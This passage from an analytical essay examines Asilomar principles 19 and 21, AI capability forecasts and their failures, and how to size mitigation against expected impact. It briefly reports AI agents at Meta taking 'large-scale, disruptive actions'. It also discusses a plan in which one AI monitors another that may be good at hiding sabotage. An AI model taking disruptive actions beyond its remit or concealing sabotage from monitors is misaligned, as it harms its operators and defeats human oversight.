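The wording of principle 19 arguably also covers the opposite mistake of assuming that AI has no upper limits, since that is itself a strong assumption about upper limits. Sandberg takes this view in a post, writing that the principle as the institute worded it "goes both ways". Sandberg suggests that problem-solving systems might turn out to be unable to keep more than seven things in mind at once, which would limit the depth of their insights, or that manipulating people socially might not be a tractable task. If the principle does apply in both directions, Conn's advice to assume no limits breaches the principle it explains. Yampolskiy's advice does too if he meant it as a belief, but it would be acceptable as a case to plan for.

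Expecting too much of AI can also do harm, such as needless policy, although the title "Capability Caution" and the institute's commentary both suggest that the danger lies in expecting too little. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent, and argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic interventions. If that is right, a government that restricted AI heavily because it assumed there were no limits would have imposed a large burden *c* for very little benefit. But the essay presents its thesis partly as a prediction about the foreseeable future, so capability caution applies to it too. A government that relied on it would need to know what would happen if the prediction failed.

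The other problem arises when AI is used as a safeguard. Suppose a laboratory plans to have one AI system monitor another for signs of sabotage. The plan works only if the monitor is good enough, and assuming that AI has no limits would make the plan look sounder than it is. The post's advice is to assume that such monitoring is hard to do well. A cautious planner would therefore assume that the monitored system is good at hiding sabotage and that the monitor is bad at noticing it. These are compatible as planning assumptions, though they look inconsistent as beliefs about the same technology, because each is the unfavorable case for its part of the plan.

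A better clause would have warned equally against plans that depend on AI staying below a certain level of capability and plans that depend on AI reaching one. It would have kept the point of principle 19 and also covered the case of the minister's hospitals.

### A Chinese translation

The computer science website of Shanghai Jiao Tong University carries a bilingual copy of the Future of Life Institute's principles in which the Chinese text of principle 19 means nearly the opposite of the English. Translated back into English, it would read, "We should avoid excessively high assumptions about the upper limit of future AI capabilities, but there is as yet no consensus on this point." "Strong" has become "excessively high" (过高), so the principle now warns against setting the ceiling too high. Someone who believed that AI would never match a human doctor would easily comply with the Chinese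 version, but Yampolskiy would not.

The Chinese version also changes the role of the lack of consensus. In English it is the reason to avoid strong assumptions, but in Chinese it is an admission that people do not agree on the norm, which is odd given the institute's 90% rule. The English wording is partly responsible for this mistake, because "there being no consensus" leaves out the subject of the disagreement and a translator has to supply one.

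The Chinese copy's wording on ceilings was probably an error and not an attempt to change the policy, because the copy also garbles principles unrelated to ceilings. Principle 6 is that AI systems should be safe, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible", but the Chinese version is a requirement to verify their applicability and feasibility. In principle 21, the requirement that mitigation be commensurate with expected impact becomes a requirement for targeted efforts to reduce foreseeable impact, which removes the proportionality.

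The copy does not credit a translator, and the Future of Life Institute links to its own Chinese page, so the Shanghai wording should not be treated as official. A single university copy also does not show that Chinese readers generally met the principle in this form. It does show how easily a translation can lose one of the sentence's two warnings. The Chinese version keeps the warning against expecting too much, which English readers tend to overlook, but omits the warning against expecting too little, the one the institute stressed.

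### A heading under non-maleficence

The phrase "capability caution" was also used in Europe, and there too it lost its original meaning. AI4People was a European initiative, launched in February 2018, in which the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi led a committee of 12 experts. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared 47 principles from six documents, including the Asilomar list and the Montreal Declaration. They sorted these under the four standard principles of medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and added a fifth, explicability, which covers whether people can understand an AI system and hold someone responsible for it.

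They gave non-maleficence the subtitle "Privacy, Security and 'Capability Caution'". The text below it covers privacy first, then other ways of avoiding the misuse of AI. It cites the Asilomar list for specific warnings about an arms race, recursive self-improvement and the need for "caution" around "upper limits on future AI capabilities". The quoted words are accurate, but the sentence omits "avoid strong assumptions", which is the content of the norm. Principle 19 was a warning about what planners might wrongly believe. Without the omitted words, caution around upper limits could mean doubting them, respecting them or taking care as AI approaches them. Because the passage is about misuse, a reader would naturally take the phrase as a warning about what very capable AI might do.

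Rossi was one of the co-authors. In Conn's article she had welcomed the principle because she saw no limit to how far AI could augment people. Floridi and colleagues also considered AI's potential benefits, and warned repeatedly that people would lose them by underusing AI out of fear. But they did not connect this with capability caution, which they had treated as a matter of avoiding harm.

A year later, *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) kept "Capability Caution" in the heading but dropped the remaining mention of upper limits. The text still reports that the Asilomar principles warn of an arms race and of recursive self-improvement, but it does not explain "Capability Caution". A reader who had never seen the Asilomar list would probably take the phrase to mean being careful with powerful AI.

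Principle 19 is a counterexample to Floridi and Cowls's claim that their five principles "capture every one of the 47 principles" in the six documents. Floridi and Cowls found it unclear whether the duty to do no harm falls on the people who develop AI or on the technology, but Principle 19 places no such duty on either. It concerns the beliefs behind a plan, so someone can breach it without harming anyone, or do great harm while complying with it.

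The difference matters because the framework was influential. According to Floridi and Cowls, the European Commission's expert group on AI largely adopted it in its ethics guidelines, which in turn influenced an OECD recommendation that reached 42 countries. Their table of the five principles lists both documents as including non-maleficence. As with the count by Jobin and colleagues, that heading is too broad to show whether a document warned against assuming a ceiling on AI capabilities.

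## Claims about what AI could not do, checked against results

The value of Asilomar Principle 19 depends on how often people make the mistake it warns against. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports what AI researchers expected in May and June 2016, about seven months before the Asilomar conference. The survey team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the previous year, and 352 replied.

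### What researchers expected

The main question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Some respondents gave the years by which they thought this was 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and others gave its probability within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average was a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45.

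The survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, with a few dozen people answering about each. The median forecast for AI "routinely and autonomously" proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals was 43.4 years, or about 2059. Respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, by about 2050, and to write a bestselling book by 2049. They expected robots to manage some physical chores much sooner, folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by about 2022 and assembling any LEGO set from its instructions by late 2024.

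Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the survey in autumn 2023 with 2,778 respondents and compared the results with those from 2016 and 2022. In each round, a smaller group answered a nearly identical question about occupations instead of tasks. The table gives the year in which the average forecast reached each probability.

| Machines outperform people at | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
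|---|---|---|---|
| every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The median forecast for when AI could do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Forecasts for the 32 narrower tasks changed less over that year. On average they moved one year earlier, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. The forecast for proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals hardly changed from 2022, at 22 years, or about 2045. The 2023 survey also included a new question about famous unsolved mathematics problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems. Respondents expected AI to need 27 years, until about 2050, to solve one "without more input from humans".

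Someone who thinks a result 50% likely by 2059 may also think it 10% likely by 2030, so these medians don't rule out earlier results. They also depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2023, people who named years for fixed probabilities gave a median of 17 years until machines could do every task, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years gave a median of 34. Asking about occupations instead of tasks added about 70 years, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Forecasts also varied by background. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at everything in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it to take 74. Principle 19 correctly stated that there was no consensus.

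A planner who read 2059 as the earliest date for machine mathematics would have made a strong assumption that the survey did not support. In the earlier example, it was worthwhile for a government to prepare for a dangerous system at any probability above 0.5%, so a 10% chance by 2025 mattered much more to that decision than a median of 2061.

### Ceilings that gave way

In 1997 Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, told the *New York Times* that it might take a computer a hundred years or more to beat people at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

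In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a skill that programmers would struggle to reduce to rules. They may well have been right about the rules, but engineers found that cars could learn much of the skill from data, and Waymo now carries passengers in several American cities without a driver. A predicted limit on what AI can do can fail this way even when the prediction is right about the methods available at the time.

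When AI does something people thought it could not, they often propose a narrower limit. AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million practice games and Lee about 50,000, so Grace and colleagues asked in 2016 when AI would beat the best players after practising only as much as they had. The median answer was 17.6 years. In the 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare this to reaching a false summit. They argue that critics may be justified in setting a new test after AI passes the old one, because passing may reveal that the old test measured less than everyone thought. For example, language models can arguably pass the Turing test without having all the abilities that people once expected of any machine that passed it.

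This is harder to argue about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the Millennium Prize problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems relied only on Lean's standard axioms, and that a second, independently written checker found no errors. Three years before the proof, researchers had estimated that such a result was 27 years away.

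The result does not quite match the wording of the forecasters' question. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting with an easier version of the problem, and Claude supplied a key idea near the end. That is more human input than the survey allowed. The difference matters for scoring the forecast, but not much for planning, since a government has to deal with whatever people can do with AI. One early result also does not prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated, because a median of 2050 leaves some probability for 2026. But anyone who planned on such problems staying out of reach until mid-century was wrong.

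### Narayanan and Kapoor on forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that are better argued than Hut's remark about Go. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* repeats that they do not claim progress will stop. But they argue that some tasks limit how well anyone can perform, because the outcomes depend so much on chance that nobody can predict or control them beyond a certain point. They call the error that remains at that point "irreducible error", and argue that people are already close to it in several important areas. They therefore predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

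Some predictions of when AI would match the best human forecasters already look wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* recounts that the American forecaster Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, at least on the institute's own benchmark.

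The most direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, which compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score below zero means the bots did worse. The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer gap was far too small to show that the professionals were better as a team (*p* = 0.935), although four of the ten individually beat every bot.

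*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the essay, describes the essay's predictions on forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. That is premature for forecasting, because the essay predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, and a tie is consistent with that. Metaculus's questions also extend well beyond geopolitics, to matters such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. But a tie would also occur if improving bots had just caught up with people and were about to surpass them. The bots' score should now settle around zero if people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, and keep rising if they are not.

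The potential to outperform the best human forecasters probably varies by subject. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep results uncertain. Even an extremely capable forecaster could gain only a little there. Nobody designs elections or wars this way, so a limit found in one area would not necessarily apply to another.

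There is also some doubt about how AI systems reached parity. On ForecastBench, forecasters see the market price for some questions, which already reflects what other people think. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown and that none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore look like a superforecaster on those questions by staying close to the price. Its forecasts would be no less accurate for that, but parity reached this way is weak evidence that the system could do as well where no market exists.

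In 2025 Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who has been working with an AI forecasting company, wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He suspected that they were the wrong tool because they seemed poor at producing new insights. He explains why he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). He says his claim was probably true at the time, but he no longer has reason for his suspicion now that models solve important open problems in mathematics. He also says he overrated human judgement, which people often rely on because a full analysis would take too long. An AI agent can do in half an hour what would take him a week. He still finds the agents overconfident at times, prone to misapplying probability and unable to read some web pages.

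*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people discussed political issues with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win cash prizes. The AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. After the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, the gap was 4.1 points. The AI's advantage over these coached debaters disappeared when it had to write replies of human length at human speed.

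In another of the experiments, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted this kind of evidence when discussing an earlier study in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity. They noted that people often donate voluntarily, so such tests don't show much about whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. Their prediction about self-interest therefore has not been refuted, mostly because nobody has tested it properly. However, the reasoning behind it is now weaker. They had argued that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas outside games such as chess, but in these conversations it accounted for essentially all of the AI's lead over the coached debaters.

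### Forecasts that ran ahead of the technology

People who expected fast progress have made equally confident mistakes. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "just completely obvious" that AI would overtake them. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. A medical school that had followed Hinton's advice would have worsened a shortage of radiologists. He has since withdrawn the claim.

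The Mayo Clinic's figures show that Hinton was wrong about jobs, but they do not measure how well AI reads scans. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and cheaper scan-reading can lead hospitals to order more scans, so predicting whether AI will replace an occupation requires more than predicting what AI can do. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a page that collects news bearing on old predictions, summarises an August 2026 article that found AI had transformed the job but not eliminated it.

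Driverless cars arrived later than the companies building them predicted. Elon Musk told Tesla's investors in April 2019 that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but at the end of 2020 it had none. Uber sold its self-driving unit, and General Motors closed the robotaxi business of its subsidiary Cruise. The people who doubted that a machine could make a left turn were wrong, and so were those who expected driverless cars everywhere by 2020.

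The same happened with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. After that year, Newport decided in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* to stop reacting to predictions and focus on the effects of existing technology. This is a sensible defence against hype, but a government that did the same would never prepare for anything before it happened. The evidence on agents is mixed. *The Wire* lists a report that Meta abandoned a plan to cut some teams by 60% and rely on agents, some of which had taken "large-scale, disruptive actions". It also lists a Stanford study that found a 19% fall in entry-level employment in fields affected by AI.

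The researchers surveyed in 2016 were too optimistic about laundry, although they had been too pessimistic about mathematics. Their median forecast was that a machine would be able to fold laundry by about 2022, but respondents in 2023 still thought this was some years away. Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1980s that some intellectual work is easier for machines than the movements of a small child. Grace and colleagues also asked in 2023 when a machine would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house, and the median answer was 17 years. That forecast may prove as unreliable as the one about laundry, but a builder who planned to replace electricians with robots next year would be assuming far too much.

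### Why a list of failures can mislead

Lists of things people said AI would never do are popular, and almost every prediction on them has proved wrong. This is partly because an undated claim such as "no machine will ever write a great novel" can be proved wrong at any time but can never be proved right. A list of such claims whose outcomes are known will therefore contain only failures, however good the forecasters were. Undated optimistic claims, such as "machines will one day write great novels", can be proved right but never wrong, so only claims with a date can be tested both ways.

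People also tend to remember the predictions that were most wrong. Hut's remark about Go and Hinton's about radiologists are famous for this reason, but people rarely quote the many cautious forecasters who said in 2016 that radiologists would still have jobs in 2026. It helps to check all of one person's predictions, and Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* does this for a prominent critic of the AI industry. Luu had earlier reviewed predictions by well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong, so sceptics are not the only ones with poor records.

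A better remedy is to set the questions before anyone knows the answers. The surveys by Grace and colleagues did this, as did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute began in the summer of 2022, according to Vox. The surveys are the fairest evidence because the same people answered questions about both theorems and laundry, and nobody could later drop the questions where the forecasts had turned out badly. The forecasts erred in both directions. These errors count equally against claims of firm ceilings on AI and against the belief that AI will soon do everything, and they don't support the idea that AI has no limits.

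Preparing for dangerous AI can be worthwhile even if confident claims that AI will stay below a dangerous level are usually right. Suppose an official hears twenty such claims about the next ten years, and two turn out to be wrong. If nobody could have told in advance which two would fail, the official should have given each a 10% chance of failing, which is twenty times the 0.5% at which preparing became worthwhile.

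## Mitigation in proportion to expected impact

Capability caution lets a planner take very dangerous AI seriously, but it gives no guidance on how much to do about it. Principle 21 does. Under its norm of commensurate mitigation, effort against a risk should match the risk's *expected impact*, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over the possible outcomes:

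expected impact = *p*<sub>1</sub>*L*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*L*<sub>2</sub> + …

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam. Engineers think that in any year it has a 2% chance of causing a small flood, costing $1 million, and a 0.1% chance of causing a large one, costing $500 million. The expected impact is $20,000 plus $500,000, or $520,000 a year. Nearly all of it comes from the large flood, even though that flood is less likely, so a town that prepared only for the small one would leave most of the expected impact unaddressed.

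In everyday English, "expected" can also mean "anticipated". A planner who read the principle this way might conclude that no mitigation was due, because the dam causes no flood in almost 98% of years. The Shanghai translation's "foreseeable impact" is easily read the same way. Roman Yampolskiy took the phrase in its mathematical sense, saying that even a small probability of an existential risk matters a great deal "once multiplied by all the people it will affect".

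The norm applies to effort, not results, so a laboratory could claim to comply by spending heavily on safeguards that didn't work. It might also seem to have done too little if it removed a serious danger with an hour's work.

### Probability, damage or their product

In *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, Conn (2017) asked six researchers and philosophers, including Yampolskiy and Patrick Lin, about principle 21. Lin agreed with it in general but thought it too ambiguous. He imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world, with a probability of 0.000001%. The response could match the probability, the level of damage or the expected utility, which combines them, and Lin said each "might point you to different conclusions".

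A probability of 0.000001% is one in 100 million, which would justify almost no effort if the damage were ignored, while the damage would justify as much effort as any risk if the probability were ignored. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, multiplying the two gives 80 expected deaths, fewer than in many plane crashes. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy, according to the economist Charles Jones in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). By that measure, removing Lin's risk completely would be worth $800 million, enough to fund a good research programme but not to justify reorganising the world economy.

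The words "expected impact" favour multiplying probability by harm, whereas one clause of the 2018 Montreal Declaration applies only where misuse is highly probable. Lin's worry about using the product was that "these large numbers might break the math". At a probability of one in 100 million, the expected loss is an unremarkable 80 lives if the planner counts only the present population, but it can become enormous if the planner also counts people who would never be born. If the catastrophe prevented a trillion future lives, the expected loss would be 10,000 lives. If it prevented a million trillion, the expected loss would be 10 billion, more than the number of people now alive, and the planner would have to rank this very remote risk above an epidemic that was certain to kill a billion. The ranking would also depend on a probability that nobody can measure. At one in 100 billion, the expected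 loss would fall to 10 million and the epidemic would come first. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it lets minute probabilities of enormous outcomes override everything else.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends what looks like a similar principle, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This follows from the definition of expected impact. The government's bar for preparing, *c*/*L*, likewise falls as *L* rises.

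Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 with seven people aboard after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management said they aimed for a chance of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about one in 100. For AI that might threaten the human species, Price suggests commercial aviation as a better comparison, with roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. He calls this "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk. Lin's figure of one in 100 million is a tenth of that bound.

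But if the acceptable chance of catastrophe fell in proportion to the damage, it would be much lower than Price's. NASA's target allowed 0.00007 expected deaths per launch. To keep expected deaths that low with 8 billion lives at stake, the chance of catastrophe would have to be about one in 114 trillion. No test or argument could show that a new technology meets that limit, so the rule would forbid every new technology if it were read as a condition for going ahead.

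Price avoids this result because his rule is mostly about what people may dismiss. He was criticizing a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Like Sandberg, he places the heavier burden of proof on those who would set a catastrophic risk aside. Taking a risk seriously can take little effort, so investigating even very unlikely risks does no great harm, provided that something limits the number of candidates. Price limits them by listening to experts. This excludes a stranger who announces a one in a trillion chance of doom, because no experts support the claim, but Price notes that many leading AI scientists were among those warning about AI.

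The experts' estimates are also far higher than Lin's. Jones reports that in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Even the lower figure is five million times Lin's. At that level, a planner can justify a large effort by counting only people alive today, and the paradoxes about minute probabilities don't arise. Bart Selman of Cornell University was less specific in 2017, telling Conn only that he was "quite certain it's not zero". He added that only part of the research community had to work on the problem. That limits the effort required, which makes his position defensible even at probabilities well below those in the survey.

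### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, then the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, thought the principle was based on the wrong quantity. He told Conn that attention to a risk should be proportional to "the expected usefulness of the attention" rather than to the risk's expected impact. Sometimes a smaller risk deserves more attention because nobody can do much about the larger one.

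A short derivation shows why he was right to object. Let *m* be the effort spent on a risk, in the same units as the loss *L*, and let *p*(*m*) be the probability of the loss after that effort. The total expected cost is

*p*(*m*)*L* + *m*

The best level of effort makes this total as small as possible. Setting its derivative to zero gives *p*′(*m*)*L* + 1 = 0, or

−*p*′(*m*)*L* = 1

The left side is the expected loss that one more unit of effort would prevent. If each further unit helps less than the one before, effort should increase until one more unit prevents exactly one unit of expected loss. If even the first unit prevents less than that, the best effort is zero. The condition depends on how fast effort reduces the expected loss, *p*(*m*)*L*, and not on how large that loss is.

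Take two risks and a single unit of effort to spend.

| | Larger risk | Smaller risk |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if it happens | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Probability with no effort | 10% | 5% |
| Expected loss | 1,000 | 50 |
| Probability after one unit of effort | 9.98% | 4% |
| Expected loss that the unit prevents | 2 | 10 |

The unit should go to the smaller risk, even though its expected impact is only a twentieth of the larger risk's. A planner who divided a budget in proportion to expected impact would give the smaller risk less than 5% of the money. If a second unit were available, it might well be worth spending on the larger risk, since spending 1 to save 2 is still a good bargain.

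Soares's own formula needs a correction too. Suppose that effort reduces the probability at a steady percentage rate, so that *p*(*m*) = *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*am*</sup>, where *a* is how effective each unit is. The condition then gives

*m* = ln(*a* *p*<sub>0</sub>*L*) / *a*

With an initial expected loss of 100 and *a* at 0.1, the best effort is about 23. Doubling the expected loss to 200 raises it only to about 30. Making effort ten times as effective, at the original expected loss, lowers it to about 4.6, because less effort is needed to remove most of the loss. Usefulness is therefore the right guide to where the next unit of effort should go, but it is a poor measure of how much effort to make in total.

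Excusing people from working on a risk because they can do little about it is dangerous, because early research often makes later effort more effective by finding out what would work. In 2017 hardly anyone knew how to make a superintelligent system safe. A planner who considered only the immediate reduction in the probability of harm could have concluded that initial work would achieve nothing, and would not have funded it.

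The derivation also treats the risk as coming from outside, like an asteroid, but AI developers create the risk they are supposed to mitigate and could choose not to build the system. Soares touched on this when he listed two claims he thought principle 21 left out: that people should avoid actions with appreciable existential risks whenever possible, and that many methods of designing superhumanly capable AI, including the default ones, carry such risks. Together, those claims come close to advice not to build such systems by the usual methods, and that advice probably would not have won 90% support at Asilomar.

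He offered Conn a milder replacement. It describes the threat as the development of machines that can learn and plan across many real-world domains at least as well as people, which "if mishandled, poses enormous global accident risks". In his version, the task therefore "calls for extraordinary care", and people should do what they can to keep relations within the research community "strong, collaborative, and high-trust" so that nobody feels pressured to cut corners on safety and security.

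Soares wanted a stronger version, and this one does state the danger and propose a response. But "extraordinary care" is no easier to measure than commensurate mitigation, "should do what we can" is weaker than "must", and principle 5 already covered racing. The rewording also drops the original's faulty formula without offering another, and it omits tractability, which Soares had called perhaps his biggest concern.

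### Knight Capital

Dan Weld endorsed principle 21, asking how anyone could disagree with taking precautions, but he was uneasy about what he saw as its premise, that AI had a significant probability of posing an existential risk. He thought the immediate danger depended less on a system's intelligence than on its autonomy, meaning what it has the power to do and what constrains it. He gave the example of Knight Capital, an American financial firm whose automated trading system lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. DeepMind's AlphaGo was far more intelligent, he said, but it "can't hurt anyone".

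Weld's example is a good reason to read principle 21 as covering near-term risks too. Its text covers all risks from AI systems, and "especially" only adds emphasis. The example also shows that predicting a system's capability is not enough to predict its harm. A mediocre program with access to a firm's money can do more damage than a brilliant one that can only play a board game, so *L* depends on what people connect a system to. Anca Dragan of Berkeley also told Conn she worried that, in the near term, AI agents would behave in surprising ways because people are bad at specifying objectives and constraints.

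Principle 21 works best on risks of this kind. A trading firm can estimate how often its software fails and knows how much money the software can access. If a fault has a 1% chance of losing $440 million, the expected loss is $4.4 million, so a $100,000 test that would catch the fault is worth running. An automatic cut-off after the first few million dollars of losses would also help, by reducing the loss *L* instead of the probability *p*. Nobody has a record of past failures from which to estimate *p* or *L* for the existential risks that the principle singles out.

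### Without a ceiling or an agreed probability

Principles 19 and 21 are awkward to apply together because principle 21 makes effort depend on expected impact, which has no settled value under the conditions described in principle 19. A planner who must not assume a ceiling on AI capabilities has no obvious largest harm to use for *L*, and experts disagree about *p*. Jones uses a 1% chance of extinction as a baseline, while the survey's medians are 5% and 10%. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe in one scenario and 25% in another, but presents neither figure as an estimate. Even if the size of the harm is held fixed, expected impact varies by a factor of 75 between probabilities of 1% and 75%.

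The harm to people now alive has a limit even if AI capabilities do not, since no system can kill more than 8 billion of them. The figure becomes open-ended only if the planner counts future generations. Disagreement about the probability of harm is a harder problem than the size of the harm, but it matters less than it seems for some decisions. In the formula with steady returns, raising the initial expected loss from 100 to 7,500 raises the best effort from 23 to about 66, so a 75-fold disagreement about the risk becomes a roughly threefold disagreement about how much effort to make. Other assumptions about returns would give a different ratio, but the gap will shrink whenever returns diminish quickly.

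Some choices about mitigation don't depend on the probability of catastrophe. In Gan's model, an AI laboratory divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and paying customers, starting from shares of 50%, 5% and 45%. A regulator wants more safety research but limits how much service the customers may lose. At the main setting of that limit, moving computing power from customers to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in the first scenario and from 25% to 14% in the second. Whether customers or capability research can give up the computing power with less loss depends on other things, such as how much of the laboratory's capacity can serve customers once the research is finished. The point at which the answer changes is the same in both scenarios, so two people who disagree strongly about the danger could still agree about where the computing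 power should come from.

The two sides could not agree about an expensive precaution. In the earlier example of a government preparing for a dangerous system, a precaution that cost 50 was worthwhile only if the probability was above 25%. It would be well worth its cost at 75% and a waste at 1%. Both sides could cite principle 21 without misreading it.

### Proportionality as a limit on precaution

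European regulators had already faced this difficulty with food and chemicals. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) covers threats to the environment and to human, animal and plant health. It requires precautionary measures to be proportional to a "chosen level of protection" rather than to expected impact, so this kind of proportionality can be applied without an agreed value for *p*. Choosing that level means deciding how much risk is acceptable to society, which the Commission treats as a political responsibility. Officials then look for measures that achieve it. They are not to use the lack of a quantified probability as a reason for doing nothing, and they should consider a minority scientific view if its proponents are credible.

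It also sets limits on precaution. Measures "must not aim at zero risk", and regulators should consider less restrictive alternatives that would protect people equally well, such as tighter controls or reduced exposure. A total ban may be out of proportion to a potential risk, but it is sometimes the only possible response. Regulators must compare the benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting, and give public health more weight than economic considerations. They must also review their measures as the science develops. The Commission accepted that firms must supply evidence of safety before selling products such as drugs, pesticides and food additives, but it refused to make this reversed burden of proof a general rule.

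Eight days before the Commission published the communication, the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, urged it not to restrict precaution for financial reasons, as Agence Europe's *In a memorandum, the EEB sets out its concept of "precautionary principle* (2000) reported. The Commission compromised, calling for an economic cost-benefit analysis only "where appropriate and feasible".

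Requiring commensurate mitigation can limit precaution in the same way, because an effort far larger than the risk warrants isn't commensurate either. If a company puts the chance of a $100 billion accident at 0.001%, the expected loss is $1 million, and the company can cite principle 21 to refuse a $10 million safety test. An outside critic who puts the chance at 1% calculates an expected loss of $1 billion and considers the test very cheap by comparison. In Europe, a public authority would have chosen the level of protection, and the company would have to meet it. The Asilomar list doesn't assign that choice to anyone, so in practice the company's own estimate prevails.

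Weld gave preference to nearer dangers, but the Commission cautioned regulators against considering only immediate risks, even though proportionality is easier to judge for those. Some harms appear ten or twenty years after exposure or affect future generations, and they can be prevented only at the time of exposure. The same reasoning applies to AI design choices if those made today determine how controllable later systems will be.

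### Jones's estimate

Jones, who teaches at Stanford, has made the most explicit attempt to put numbers on a clause like principle 21, although he doesn't mention the Asilomar list. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

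In his model a representative person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. Spending *x* lowers the risk from δ<sub>0</sub> according to

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ<sub>0</sub> + φδ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−α*x*</sup>

Here φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and α is how quickly spending removes it. (Jones also includes population, which he sets to one.) The person should spend on reducing the risk until the last dollar does as much good there as it would have done through consumption. This is the stopping rule from Soares's objection, refined to reflect that giving up consumption hurts more as less of it remains.

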